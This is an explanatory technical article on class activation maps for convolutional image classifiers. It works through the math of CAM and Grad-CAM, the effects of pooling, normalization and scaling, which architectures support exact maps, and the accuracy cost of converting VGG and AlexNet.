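# Architectural constraints and gradient dependence in class activation mapping for convolutional networks

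## What a class activation map is

A class activation map is a heatmap that marks which parts of an image contributed to a classifier's score for one category. The classifier is a convolutional neural network, a program trained on labelled pictures that takes in an image's pixels and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "hen", "barbell" or "palace". The scores alone don't show whether "duck" ranked highest because of the bird or because of the pond. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM) in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* as a way to find out, using values the network already computes to produce the scores. Dozens of later methods use the same basic approach, and the whole family is usually called "CAM methods".

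### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small blocks of numbers adjusted during training. Each filter slides over the image, and at every position the layer multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The Stanford lecture slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), *Image Classification with CNNs*, give the example of a 5 × 5 × 3 filter on an image with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel. Each position yields one number, the sum of 75 products plus a constant. The filter fits in 28 positions along each side (32 − 5 + 1), so the output is a 28 × 28 grid.

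That grid is a feature map, or channel, written $A_k$ for filter number $k$. Six filters produce six feature maps, and each filter in the next layer runs over all six at once. Filters in the first layer tend to respond to edges and contrasting colours, while those in deeper layers tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. Every CAM method depends on the fact that a feature map keeps the layout of the image, so a high value in its top left corner means that the filter's pattern appeared somewhere near the top left of the image.

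Two simpler operations sit between the convolutional layers. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative value with zero. Pooling shrinks the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. In the extreme case, global average pooling reduces a whole feature map to the mean of its values. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer typically produces maps of only 14 × 14 or 7 × 7 cells, but it produces many of them, 1,024 in the networks that Zhou and colleagues trained.

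Everything between the chosen feature maps and the output is the head. It may be a single layer or a stack of fully connected layers, in which each output depends on every input. The head produces the class scores, or logits, written $S_c$ for class $c$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the probability of "duck" can rise just because the score for "goose" fell. This is a good reason to explain $S_c$ rather than $P_c$, as most of the methods below do, though some use $P_c$.

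The gradient of the score $S_c$ is the collection of its derivatives with respect to each cell of the feature maps. Each derivative is the change in $S_c$ per unit of change in one cell, for a tiny change with all the other cells held fixed. If a derivative is 0.3, raising the cell by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003. Because the derivative is a local rate, it need not predict how the score would change if the cell were set to zero.

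Backpropagation computes gradients by starting at the score and applying the chain rule backwards, layer by layer, which gives the derivatives for all cells in one pass. Working forwards would take roughly one evaluation of the function for each input, according to course notes from the University of Edinburgh. With 1,024 maps of 14 × 14 cells, that would mean about 200,000 runs of the head for a single image.

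### The weighted sum

Most CAM methods compute their heatmap for class $c$ as

$$H_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A_k\Big)$$

where $w_k^c$ is the channel weight, a single number that multiplies the whole of feature map $k$. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, give this as the common form. The original CAM has the sum without the ReLU. A few members of the family depart further from the formula: LayerCAM, for example, gives each location in a map its own weight.

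A toy case with two feature maps of four cells each shows the arithmetic. Suppose that $A_1$ responds to beaks and $A_2$ to branches:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the class "bird", let the weights be 2 and −1. The weighted sum and its ReLU are then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & -2 \\ 2 & -3 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

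and the heat sits on the left, where the beak is. For the class "tree", with weights −1 and 2, the same two feature maps would put all the heat on the right. Zhou and colleagues show the effect on a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part.

The ReLU discards the cells that count against the class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) justify this in *Grad-CAM* by arguing that these cells probably belong to other categories in the image. They report that without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlight more than the target class.

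### Scaling and enlargement

The raw values of $H_c$ have no natural unit, and their range varies a great deal from image to image. Before anyone colours the map or cuts it off at a threshold, the software therefore scales it, separately for each image. There are two common ways to do this:

$$\text{max scaling: } \frac{H}{\max H} \qquad\qquad \text{min-max scaling: } \frac{H - \min H}{\max H - \min H}$$

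Min-max scaling always fills the range from 0 to 1. Max scaling also sets the peak to 1 but leaves zero unchanged, so negative values stay negative if no ReLU has removed them.

This step determines which errors in the channel weights can show up in the heatmap. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the heatmap unchanged under both formulas, because the factor cancels. In the toy example, weights of 0.002 and −0.001 give the same heatmap as 2 and −1. A method can therefore make all its weights too small by the same factor without harming the heatmap, as long as rounding error is negligible. The heatmap is distorted when some weights shrink more than others. If all the weights are exactly zero, the formula divides zero by zero and produces no heatmap.

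The same cancellation means that a viewer can't tell which of two classes had more support by comparing the brightness of their heatmaps. Every scaled map has a maximum of 1 unless it is blank, so the map for a class with a negligible score can look as bright as the map for the winning class. In one of their tests, Selvaraju and colleagues used the unscaled values to reject a predicted category if its map's highest value fell below a threshold, which would be impossible after scaling.

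The choice between max scaling and min-max scaling also matters. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, illustrate this with a raw map, without ReLU, whose values run from −0.1 to 0.4. Max scaling leaves a cell with the value 0 at 0, while min-max scaling raises it to 0.2. If a single cell drops to −1, min-max scaling raises every zero cell to about 0.71, so a region that contributed nothing to the score looks warm. Kim and colleagues found that such low values are not rare, and that nearly the whole picture can be marked as the object in affected images.

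They measured the effects on a standard set of bird photographs. Each method used its best threshold, and its score was the percentage of boxes that matched the true ones, averaged over three levels of strictness and three networks. Their scaling rule subtracts a low percentile of the map instead of its minimum.

| Method | Min-max scaling | Max scaling | Percentile rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 61.1 | 62.4 | 64.3 |
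| Hide-and-Seek | 60.6 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

Hide-and-Seek trains the classifier on images with random patches hidden, so that it learns to use more of the object. With the same trained networks, it scores slightly worse than plain CAM under min-max scaling and three points better under max scaling. A comparison of CAM methods is therefore hard to interpret if it doesn't state the scaling. The problem mostly disappears for maps that have passed through a ReLU, because if at least one cell is zero, the minimum is zero and the two formulas agree.

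The last step enlarges the map to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a blend of the values of the nearest cells. On a 224-pixel image, one cell of a 7 × 7 map covers 32 × 32 pixels. The smooth outlines of a typical heatmap come from this blending and are a poor guide to where the evidence stops. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that the enlargement introduces artefacts and hides fine detail. Maps from earlier layers are sharper, with 56 × 56 cells for instance, but standard CAM methods tend to give noisier and less class-specific results at those layers.

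### Where the channel weights come from

Methods that use this formula differ mainly in how they choose $w_k^c$. The original CAM copies the weights from the classifier's final layer, which works only for networks with a particular architecture. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the gradient of the class score, averaged over that map. Other methods run the network again on altered inputs or feature maps and derive the weights from the output. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map, and Ablation-CAM sets feature maps to zero.

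Pham (2023), in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, uses the common division of CAM's successors into gradient-based and gradient-free methods. Eigen-CAM is a gradient-free method that takes the main pattern of variation in the feature maps and ignores the class scores. It needs no gradients or extra runs of the network, but its map is not specific to any class.

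There are now many CAM methods. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers published since 2016 and sorted them into eight categories. The largest are gradient-free methods, explanations for convolutional networks (Grad-CAM and its relatives), methods for sharper maps, and hybrids that combine CAM with extra training or supervision. The number of methods must be higher than the review suggests, because it covered only selected publishers and conferences. It also left out the many papers that only use Grad-CAM to illustrate an application.

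Some of the newer categories apply to architectures other than convolutional networks. According to Li and colleagues, convolutional networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, and transformers have led since 2021. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, so a CAM-style method for it needs a substitute for the feature map. The weighted sum applies to convolutional networks without modification.

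### Explaining a classifier and locating an object

People use these maps for two purposes. One is to locate objects without having to draw boxes around them in the training images. Zhou and colleagues kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. They tested this on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, with five guesses allowed per image, each a category and a box. Their best version, which added some hand-made rules for choosing boxes, failed on 37.1% of the test images. AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes, failed on 34.2%, and a fully supervised network of the same type as theirs failed on 26.7%.

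Class activation maps are also used to check what a classifier relies on. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on further images from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test. Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. It had learned to do so because 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

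A map used to locate objects should cover the whole object and nothing else. When the goal is to check a classifier, the map should instead cover whatever the classifier used, a property the literature calls faithfulness. The doctor and nurse case shows how much these criteria can differ. The map highlighted the person in the picture, so someone checking only whether it had found the person would have seen nothing wrong.

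A heatmap can also be faithful to the network but look wrong to a person. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on these images will learn to detect the cross. A faithful heatmap will highlight the cross, and a doctor who expects to see a tumour will call it a bad map.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, formalized this conflict in a proof. Suppose that a map gives each patch of the image the exact probability of the class given what the patch shows. Photographs of ducks nearly always contain water and seldom show the feet, so water may predict the class better than feet do. If the probabilities are 0.95 for the head, 0.7 for water and 0.5 for feet, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. A threshold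 can separate object from background only if every part of the object predicts the class better than every background patch does. Otherwise, even a perfect map of the evidence cannot outline the object. Choe and colleagues suggest changing the data instead, for example by adding more ducks with visible feet and more pictures of water without ducks.

Boxes and outlines drawn by people are therefore a doubtful standard for judging faithfulness, because a map can miss the outline and still correctly show what the network used. Domeniconi and colleagues avoided this problem by building a dataset in which a faithful map should also match the outline. They pasted circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and took the backgrounds for all the classes from the same pool, so that the background carried no information about the class. Their networks reached about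 99% accuracy on test images with backgrounds that were not in the training set. On those images, the shape's outline is a reasonable stand-in for what the network used, and heat on the background counts as an error in the map.

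## Why the original method needs global average pooling

For the values in a class activation map to add up to the class score, the network has to average each feature map over the whole image and feed the averages into a single linear layer. Anyone can then check the map's faithfulness with arithmetic, without a special dataset. Papers usually treat the averaging and the linear layer as one requirement, but they serve different purposes, and a network can lack either one.

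### The derivation

Zhou and colleagues start from the way such a network computes a class score. With $Z$ for the number of cells in a map and $A_k(i,j)$ for the value of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, global average pooling yields the pooled value

$$F_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j)$$

The linear layer multiplies each pooled value by the class weight $w_k^c$, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias $b_c$:

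$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k + b_c$$

Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because, they report, it has little or no effect on classification performance. Inserting the first formula into the second gives a double sum, and the order of the two sums doesn't matter:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A_k(i,j)}_{M_c(i,j)}$$

The network computes the left-hand version, which averages each channel to one number before combining the channels. The right-hand version combines the channels at each position separately. Both give the same score, but only the right-hand version produces an intermediate value for every position. These values form the class activation map, $M_c(i,j)$, and their mean is the class score.

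Zhou and colleagues describe the pooling as an average but define $F_k$ as a sum, so the cells of their map add up to the score instead of averaging to it. The two versions differ by the factor $Z$, which is 49 for a 7 × 7 map and cancels when the software scales the heatmap.

A small example makes the swap concrete. Take two feature maps with class weights 2 and −1:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

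The pooled values are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The class activation map is

$$M = 2A_1 - A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its mean is 6/4 = 1.5. Dividing each cell by 4 gives its share of the score: the top left cell contributes 2 and the bottom right cell takes away 0.5. Softmax plays no part in any of this, and Zhou and colleagues note that the same technique works for regression, where the network outputs a quantity instead of a category.

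### What the sum leaves out

If the bias were 3, the score would be 4.5, but the mean of the map would still be 1.5. In *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning*, Zhu, Yang and Chen (2019) keep the bias as a residual, a part of the score that belongs to no position. Adding it to every cell would make the mean equal the score, but the cells would become 11, 3, 3 and 1, and the cell that counted against the class would look like weak support for it.

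A related problem comes from softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, point out that adding the same constant to every class's map leaves all the probabilities unchanged but alters the heatmap under max scaling. Min-max scaling removes a constant shift, but not one that varies by position, which happens when one channel's weight rises by the same amount for every class. In the example, raising the second weight by 2 for all classes changes the bottom right cell from −2 to 2 without changing any probability. So CAM accounts for the score, but the probability is compatible with many different maps. Subtracting one class's map from another's avoids this problem because any shift they share cancels.

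The exact relationship between the map and the score also holds only for the raw map. Kim and colleagues observe that the values of the scaled map don't add up to the probability. In the example, applying a ReLU and max scaling leaves a 1 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere, which isn't enough to recover the score of 1.5.

### Equal pooling and linearity

The derivation relies on two premises: every position has the same weight, $1/Z$, in the pooled value, and the score is a linear function of the pooled values, up to an additive constant.

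In *Network In Network*, Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) proposed replacing the fully connected layers at the end of a network with global average pooling. They noted that the two operations are similar, since both apply a linear transformation to the flattened feature maps, in which all the cells are lined up in one list. A fully connected layer can learn any weights, whereas global average pooling fixes them at $1/Z$ for every cell of the channel being averaged and zero for all other cells.

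It's possible to drop the first premise and keep the second by flattening the maps and applying one linear layer. Each class then has a separate weight for every channel at every position:

$$S_c = \sum_{i,j}\sum_k W_k^c(i,j)\,A_k(i,j) + b_c$$

The inner sum is still the contribution of one position. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, rely on this to extend exact maps to such networks. But a network with 1,024 maps of 7 × 7 cells now has 50,176 weights per class where it had 1,024, and no single number can stand in for the 49 that belong to one channel. Suppose that channel 1 has these position weights and feature map:

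$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top left cell contributes 4 and the bottom right cell contributes −4. A channel weight multiplies the whole map, so any weight would give both cells the same value.

Dropping the second premise causes a bigger problem. Suppose the network keeps the global average pooling from the first example but passes the pooled values through a hidden unit $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(F_1 + F_2 - 1)$, and the score is $2h$. With pooled values of 1 and 0.5, $h$ is 0.5 and the score is 1. Setting either the top left or the bottom right cell alone to zero reduces the score to 0. Each cell therefore seems to account for the entire score, and the two losses add up to 2. Because the hidden unit responds to the combination of the two patterns, the network never computes a separate share for each position.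 Giving each cell half the score would be a convention imposed from outside the network.

Global average pooling followed by a linear layer is sufficient for an exact position-by-position account of a class score, but it isn't necessary, since flattening followed by a linear layer also provides one. Because global average pooling treats all positions equally, the account needs only one weight per channel for each class.

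### Other ways of pooling

Global max pooling keeps only the largest value of each feature map. *Viraliency* (Alameda-Pineda, Pilzer and colleagues, 2017), a study of which parts of an image make it spread on social networks, gives the formulas for max and average pooling. It also covers top-N pooling, which averages the N largest values. This equals max pooling when N is 1 and average pooling when N is the number of positions in the map. *Global Weighted Average Pooling Bridges Pixel-level Localization and Image-level Classification* (Qiu, 2018) describes a fourth kind, in which a small side branch of the network assigns each position a weight. The weights add up to 1, and all channels share them.

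Average, max and top-N pooling divide the score among the positions in the same proportions if each feature map has only one active cell, so a comparison needs a fuller map. Let the top right cell of $A_1$ be 3 instead of 0 and leave everything else as in the first example. The weighted sum that CAM draws is then

$$2A_1 - A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 6 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

whichever pooling the network uses. The actual contributions to the score depend on the pooling. The weighted version here gives the top left position a weight of 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each, and the bottom left cell contributes nothing in any version.

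| Pooling | Pooled values | Score | Top left | Top right | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.75 and 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Max | 4 and 2 | 6 | 8 | 0 | −2 |
| Top-2 | 3.5 and 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Weighted average | 2.2 and 0.4 | 4 | 3.2 | 1.2 | −0.4 |

Under max pooling, the top right cell could rise from 3 to 3.9 without changing the score of 6. An ordinary CAM would still colour that cell at three quarters of the peak when its value is 3. Zhu and colleagues treat max pooling as average pooling applied after a mask that keeps one cell per channel. The channel weights stay fixed, but they apply to masked maps, and the mask changes with the image. With these masked maps, the score again splits exactly by position.

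The top-2 contributions happen to be proportional to CAM's map, because all the cells that top-2 pooling dropped were zeros. Alameda-Pineda and colleagues let the network learn a separate N for each channel. Their score formula divides each channel by its N, but their map formula omits this division. With N = 2 for the first channel and N = 1 for the second, the top left cell contributes 4 to the score and the bottom right cell contributes −2, but the map formula gives 8 and −2. The map is exact only if each channel's weight is divided by that channel's N.

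Qiu's version still needs only one number per channel, but the finished map must also be multiplied by the shared position weights. The network computes these weights from the image through a nonlinear function, so the map shows how much each position counted but not why it received that weight. In the simpler of the two designs, no position can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, because the unnormalized weights lie between 1 and $e$.

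With max pooling, unlike averaging, the order of operations also matters. Taking the maximum of each channel and then applying the class weights gives 6 in the example, while applying the class weights first and taking the maximum of the resulting map gives 8. *Is object localization for free?* (Oquab, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) uses the second order. Its network scores every class in each window of the image, so a picture of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels yields a 58 × 26 map of scores for each class. The highest value in each map becomes the picture's score for that class. Because that score comes from a single position, the error for the class flows back only through that window during training. The network found the approximate locations of objects but not their extent.

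Zhou and colleagues attribute that limit to how pooling affects training. Under average pooling, every weak cell inside the object lowers the score, so training rewards a network for responding to all of the object's distinctive parts. Under max pooling, one strong part is enough for a high score. This argument concerns what a network learns, whereas the order of the sums can be swapped for any features.

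### Layers after the pooling

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) write in *Score-CAM* that CAM's weights are undefined if the network lacks a global pooling layer, or if it has no fully connected layer or more than one. Mathematically, this is slightly too strict, because two consecutive linear layers with nothing between them are equivalent to one, and the product of their weight matrices gives the class weights. In practice, a ReLU nearly always separates them, as in VGG, an older network that ends in three fully connected layers.

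For a single image, a ReLU either passes a hidden unit's value or blocks it, so Zhu and colleagues can treat it as a mask too and write the whole head as a linear function for that image. The hidden unit in the earlier example was on, so the score is $2F_1 + 2F_2 - 2$ and the effective channel weights are both 2. On an image where the unit is off, both weights are 0. The residual constant of −2 is also large here, at twice the size of the score, and it does not belong to any position.

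Normalization after the pooling is an intermediate case. Networks that compare images often divide the pooled values by their length, $\sqrt{\sum_k F_k^2}$. In the first example the length is about 1.12, which turns the score of 1.5 into 1.34 and the weights of 2 and −1 into 1.79 and −0.89. The length, and so the effective weights, vary between images, but within one image all the weights are divided by the same number, so the scaled heatmap doesn't change. Layer normalization also subtracts the mean across channels before it divides. Each channel's weight in the map is then its classifier weight, multiplied by the layer's scale for that channel if it has one, minus the average of these weights over all channels.

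Dividing by the length weakens the meaning of the map, because the length depends on every cell. The split assigns the bottom right cell a contribution of −0.45 to the normalized score, but removing that cell raises the score by 0.66. The derivatives of the normalized score with respect to the two pooled values are 0.72 and −1.43, so using them as weights changes the ratio from 2 : −1 to 1 : −2. The resulting map has 2.86 in the top left cell and −2.86 in the bottom right one. Its total is zero, as it would be for any image, because multiplying all the pooled values by the same positive number does not change the normalized score.

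Zhu and colleagues prove that, for the similarity score of two images, including the normalization in the gradient takes weight away from the dominant channels and scatters the map. When they used Grad-CAM to locate birds, its accuracy at the best threshold was 16.7% with the normalization included and 48.3% without it.

Batch normalization also rescales and shifts each channel, but it doesn't cause the same trouble once the network is trained. During training, it computes the scale and shift from the current batch of images. At inference, when the trained network classifies new images, it uses fixed stored values, so it is linear and can be merged with the next layer. For example, if it multiplies the second pooled value by 3 and adds 1, merging changes the class weight from −1 to −3 and the bias from 0 to −1. Anyone who copies the weights from the classifier has to include the factor of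 3.

Dropout, as Lin and colleagues describe it, randomly sets half of the activations entering the fully connected layers to zero during training. It has no effect at inference unless the network is left in training mode, in which case the map and the score no longer match.

### Class maps before the pooling

Averaging and a linear layer can be applied in either order, so a network can also apply the class weights before pooling. A 1 × 1 convolution computes a weighted sum of the channels at each cell. If its filters are the class weights, it outputs the maps $M_c$, and pooling them gives the scores. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, prove that the two arrangements produce the same scores and maps if their weights are equal. If each is trained from scratch, small differences remain because training is partly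 random. Zhang and colleagues wanted the maps during the forward pass so that they could erase the highlighted region and train a second classifier on what was left. *Weakly-supervised fire segmentation by visualizing intermediate CNN layers* (2021) starts from the same rearrangement.

The network that Lin and colleagues proposed has no linear layer after the pooling. Its last convolutional block produces one feature map per category, and the mean of each map goes straight into softmax. These feature maps are already class maps, so they need no weights, although CAM as defined in *Score-CAM* would fail here because it requires them. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) describes a variant with several feature maps per class. This variant averages the maps for a class to get its score, so each map has the same positive weight for its own class and zero weight for every other class.

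The score can still be divided exactly among positions if all nonlinear operations come before the pooling. The exact map is always the last one before the pooling. Suppose that a ReLU follows the class map of the first example, as it does in the formula for Lin and colleagues' layers. The −2 becomes 0 and the score becomes 8/4 = 2, which is still the average of the cells in the rectified map. However, one weight per channel is no longer enough to compute this map from the earlier maps $A_k$, because channel 2 has an effect only in cells where the ReLU passes the sum.

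### Why earlier layers have no class activation map

All these sums run over the cells of the final feature maps. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls it a "huge leap of trust" to treat each cell as a patch of pixels, though a defensible one because convolutional networks keep information roughly in place. In a deep network, the region of the image that can influence one cell may be far larger than the square that the heatmap colours. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) reduces this mismatch with networks that compute the features for each cell from one small patch of the image, so the evidence in that cell can only come from that patch.

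CAM can be applied only to the last feature maps, because the classifier's weights connect only those maps to the classes. Selvaraju and colleagues state that the feature maps must directly precede the softmax layer, with only the pooling and the linear step in between. Earlier maps would seem better suited to CAM because they have more cells, each of which depends on a smaller region. However, further convolutions and ReLUs lie between those maps and the class score, so the score is no longer linear in the pooled maps.

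The first example shows what goes wrong if one adds a layer beneath it. Let $A_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(B_1 - B_2)$, with

$$B_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which gives the same $A_1$ as before. In the top left cell, a small increase in $B_1$ raises the class map at twice the rate. In the top right cell it changes nothing, because the ReLU blocks the negative difference. Channel $B_1$ has no single weight even within this one image, and no weight that would carry over to the next.

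Training can supply the missing weights. *Transparency guided ensemble convolutional neural networks for stratification of pseudoprogression* (2019), which classifies brain tumour scans, averages each feature map in every convolutional layer and trains a separate softmax classifier on each layer's averages. One can then swap the sums over channels and positions at any layer, but the resulting map explains the new classifier rather than the original network. A pattern in an early layer may help the new classifier a great deal even if the original network's later layers ignore it.

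## Which networks qualify, and the cost of changing one that does not

Whether the original CAM works on a network depends only on the layers after the last feature maps, so checking the end of the network's layer list is usually enough to tell. The sizes below are for images of about 224 × 224 pixels.

| Network | Last feature maps | Head | Does the original CAM work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 of 7 × 7 | average, one linear layer | yes |
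| GoogLeNet | 1,024 of 7 × 7 | average, one linear layer | yes |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,024 of 7 × 7 | average, one linear layer | yes |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,280 of 7 × 7 | average, one linear layer | yes |
| MobileNet (first version) | 1,024 of 7 × 7 | average, one linear layer | yes |
| SqueezeNet | 1,000 of 13 × 13 | average only | yes, and it needs no weights |
| ConvNeXt-T | 768 of 7 × 7 | average, layer normalization, one linear layer | yes, with adjusted weights |
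| MobileNetV3-Large | 960 of 7 × 7 | average, 1,280 hidden units, one linear layer | no |
| AlexNet | 256 of 13 × 13 | max pooling, three fully connected layers | no |
| VGG-16 | 512 of 14 × 14 | max pooling, three fully connected layers | no |

Draelos and Carin give ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as examples of networks that qualify. *Top-GAP* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) describes the same head for EfficientNet-B0, and *ChannelNets* (2018) describes it for the first MobileNet.

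SqueezeNet follows the design of Lin and colleagues, with one final feature map for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Iandola, Han and colleagues (2016), in *SqueezeNet*, mention max pooling with a stride of 2 after the last convolution, but their table of layers lists average pooling over all 13 × 13 cells. The table must be right, because the max pooling would leave a small grid for each class instead of a single score.

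ConvNeXt is a borderline case. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) built it in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* by updating a ResNet step by step with design choices from transformers, including layer normalization. The released code also normalizes the pooled values before the linear layer. Each channel still has a single weight for a given image, but it is the adjusted weight described in the previous section. Using the classifier's stored weights instead gives a slightly different map.

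MobileNetV3 does not qualify because a nonlinear function similar to ReLU sits between the pooled averages and the classifier. The function follows a 1 × 1 convolution that earlier mobile networks placed just before the pooling to increase the number of channels. MobileNetV3's designers moved this layer after the pooling to make the network faster, since the layer is then computed at one position instead of 49. According to *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019), the redesigned last stage cut the running time by 7 milliseconds, or 11%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

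### Why VGG-16 has no weights to copy

In VGG-16, max pooling reduces the 512 final feature maps to 7 × 7 cells each. The network then flattens all 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 values into a vector and connects each value to 4,096 hidden units, which takes about 103 million weights. Each feature map accounts for 49 × 4,096 = 200,704 of these weights, none of which is specific to a class. Class-specific weights appear only in the third fully connected layer, where each class has 4,096. Those weights multiply hidden units, so they cannot be matched to the 512 feature maps.

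Deleting the ReLUs between VGG-16's three fully connected layers would merge them into one linear layer, but that layer would still treat positions differently, because it would have 25,088 weights per class, or 49 for each channel (one per position). CAM needs both linearity and equal treatment of positions, and the unmodified VGG-16 lacks both.

Counting also gives a quick test for other networks, because CAM applies only if the classifier has as many weights per class as there are feature maps. MobileNetV3-Large fails, with 1,280 weights per class and 960 maps. Equal counts are not always enough, since ConvNeXt-T has 768 of each and its weights still need adjusting.

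### What the conversion cost

To make VGG and AlexNet suitable for class activation mapping, Zhou and colleagues removed everything after the last convolutional layer and added a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters of size 3 × 3, followed by global average pooling and a linear layer with softmax. They then fine-tuned the networks, continuing training from the existing weights, on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. Training from scratch gave similar results.

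The table gives the percentage of validation images that each network got wrong with one guess (top-1) and with five (top-5).

| Network | Top-1, original | Top-1, converted | Top-5, original | Top-5, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 31.2 | 33.4 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9 | 35.0 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| AlexNet | 42.6 | 51.1 | 19.5 | 26.3 |
| AlexNet with two extra layers | 42.6 | 44.9 | 19.5 | 20.9 |

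Zhou and colleagues report a typical drop in accuracy of 1–2%. That roughly fits the top-5 figures for VGG and GoogLeNet, but every top-1 error rose by more than 2 percentage points. Selvaraju and colleagues compare the converted VGG with a publicly available VGG-16 that had a top-1 error of 30.4%, which makes the drop about 3 points. The drop is still small given how many weights were removed. VGG's three fully connected layers contain about 124 million weights, while the new layers contain fewer than 6 million. AlexNet lost the most accuracy, but adding two convolutional layers before the pooling recovered most of it.

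GoogLeNet already had the head that CAM requires, so it didn't need converting. Zhou and colleagues removed its last few convolutional layers to get maps of 14 × 14 cells instead of 7 × 7. Its 3.1-point drop in accuracy therefore came from making the map finer, not from meeting CAM's conditions.

The finer map did help to locate objects. With five guesses per image, each a category and a box, the errors on the validation set were:

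| Network and method | Localization error (%) |
|---|---|
| Shortened GoogLeNet, average pooling, CAM | 43.0 |
| Shortened GoogLeNet, max pooling, CAM | 45.3 |
| Original GoogLeNet, CAM | 49.3 |
| Original GoogLeNet, plain backpropagation to the pixels | 50.6 |

An image counts as an error if none of the five guesses names the correct category, however accurate its boxes are. Subtracting those errors leaves 29.8 points of error from the boxes alone for the shortened network with average pooling and 38.0 for the original, so the gap in box errors is wider than the gap in total errors. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the resolution of the map. That is plausible, but the shortened network also had a new layer and extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution.

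### A retrained network is a different network

CAM gives an exact map for the converted VGG, but that map explains only the converted network, so we can't rely on it to show why the original classified a picture as a hen. Selvaraju and colleagues count the need for retraining among CAM's main drawbacks, and add that the required head may not suit other tasks at all, such as writing captions or answering questions about an image.

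AlexNet's top-1 error rose by 8.5 points after conversion, so the original network was right and the converted one wrong on at least 8.5% of the validation images. For VGG the minimum is 2.2%. The real figures are probably higher, because images that only the converted network got right offset some of the increase in error.

Even if a changed network is as accurate as the original, its map may not explain the original's decisions, because two networks can give the same answers for different reasons. Nieradzik and colleagues changed the head of a ResNet-18 and retrained it on photographs of birds. Its accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.0% to 68.5%. But on pictures that showed the birds against new backgrounds, it scored 52.0%, compared with 46.8% for the standard network. The retrained network most likely relied less on the background. If so, its map would be a poor guide to the standard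 network's mistakes.

One could freeze the convolutional layers and train only a new head. This would preserve the feature maps, but the new weights would show how the new classifier uses them, which may differ from how the old fully connected layers used them.

This is a serious problem for an auditor who has to examine a model that a hospital already uses, but it hardly matters to someone who only needs bounding boxes around birds in images.

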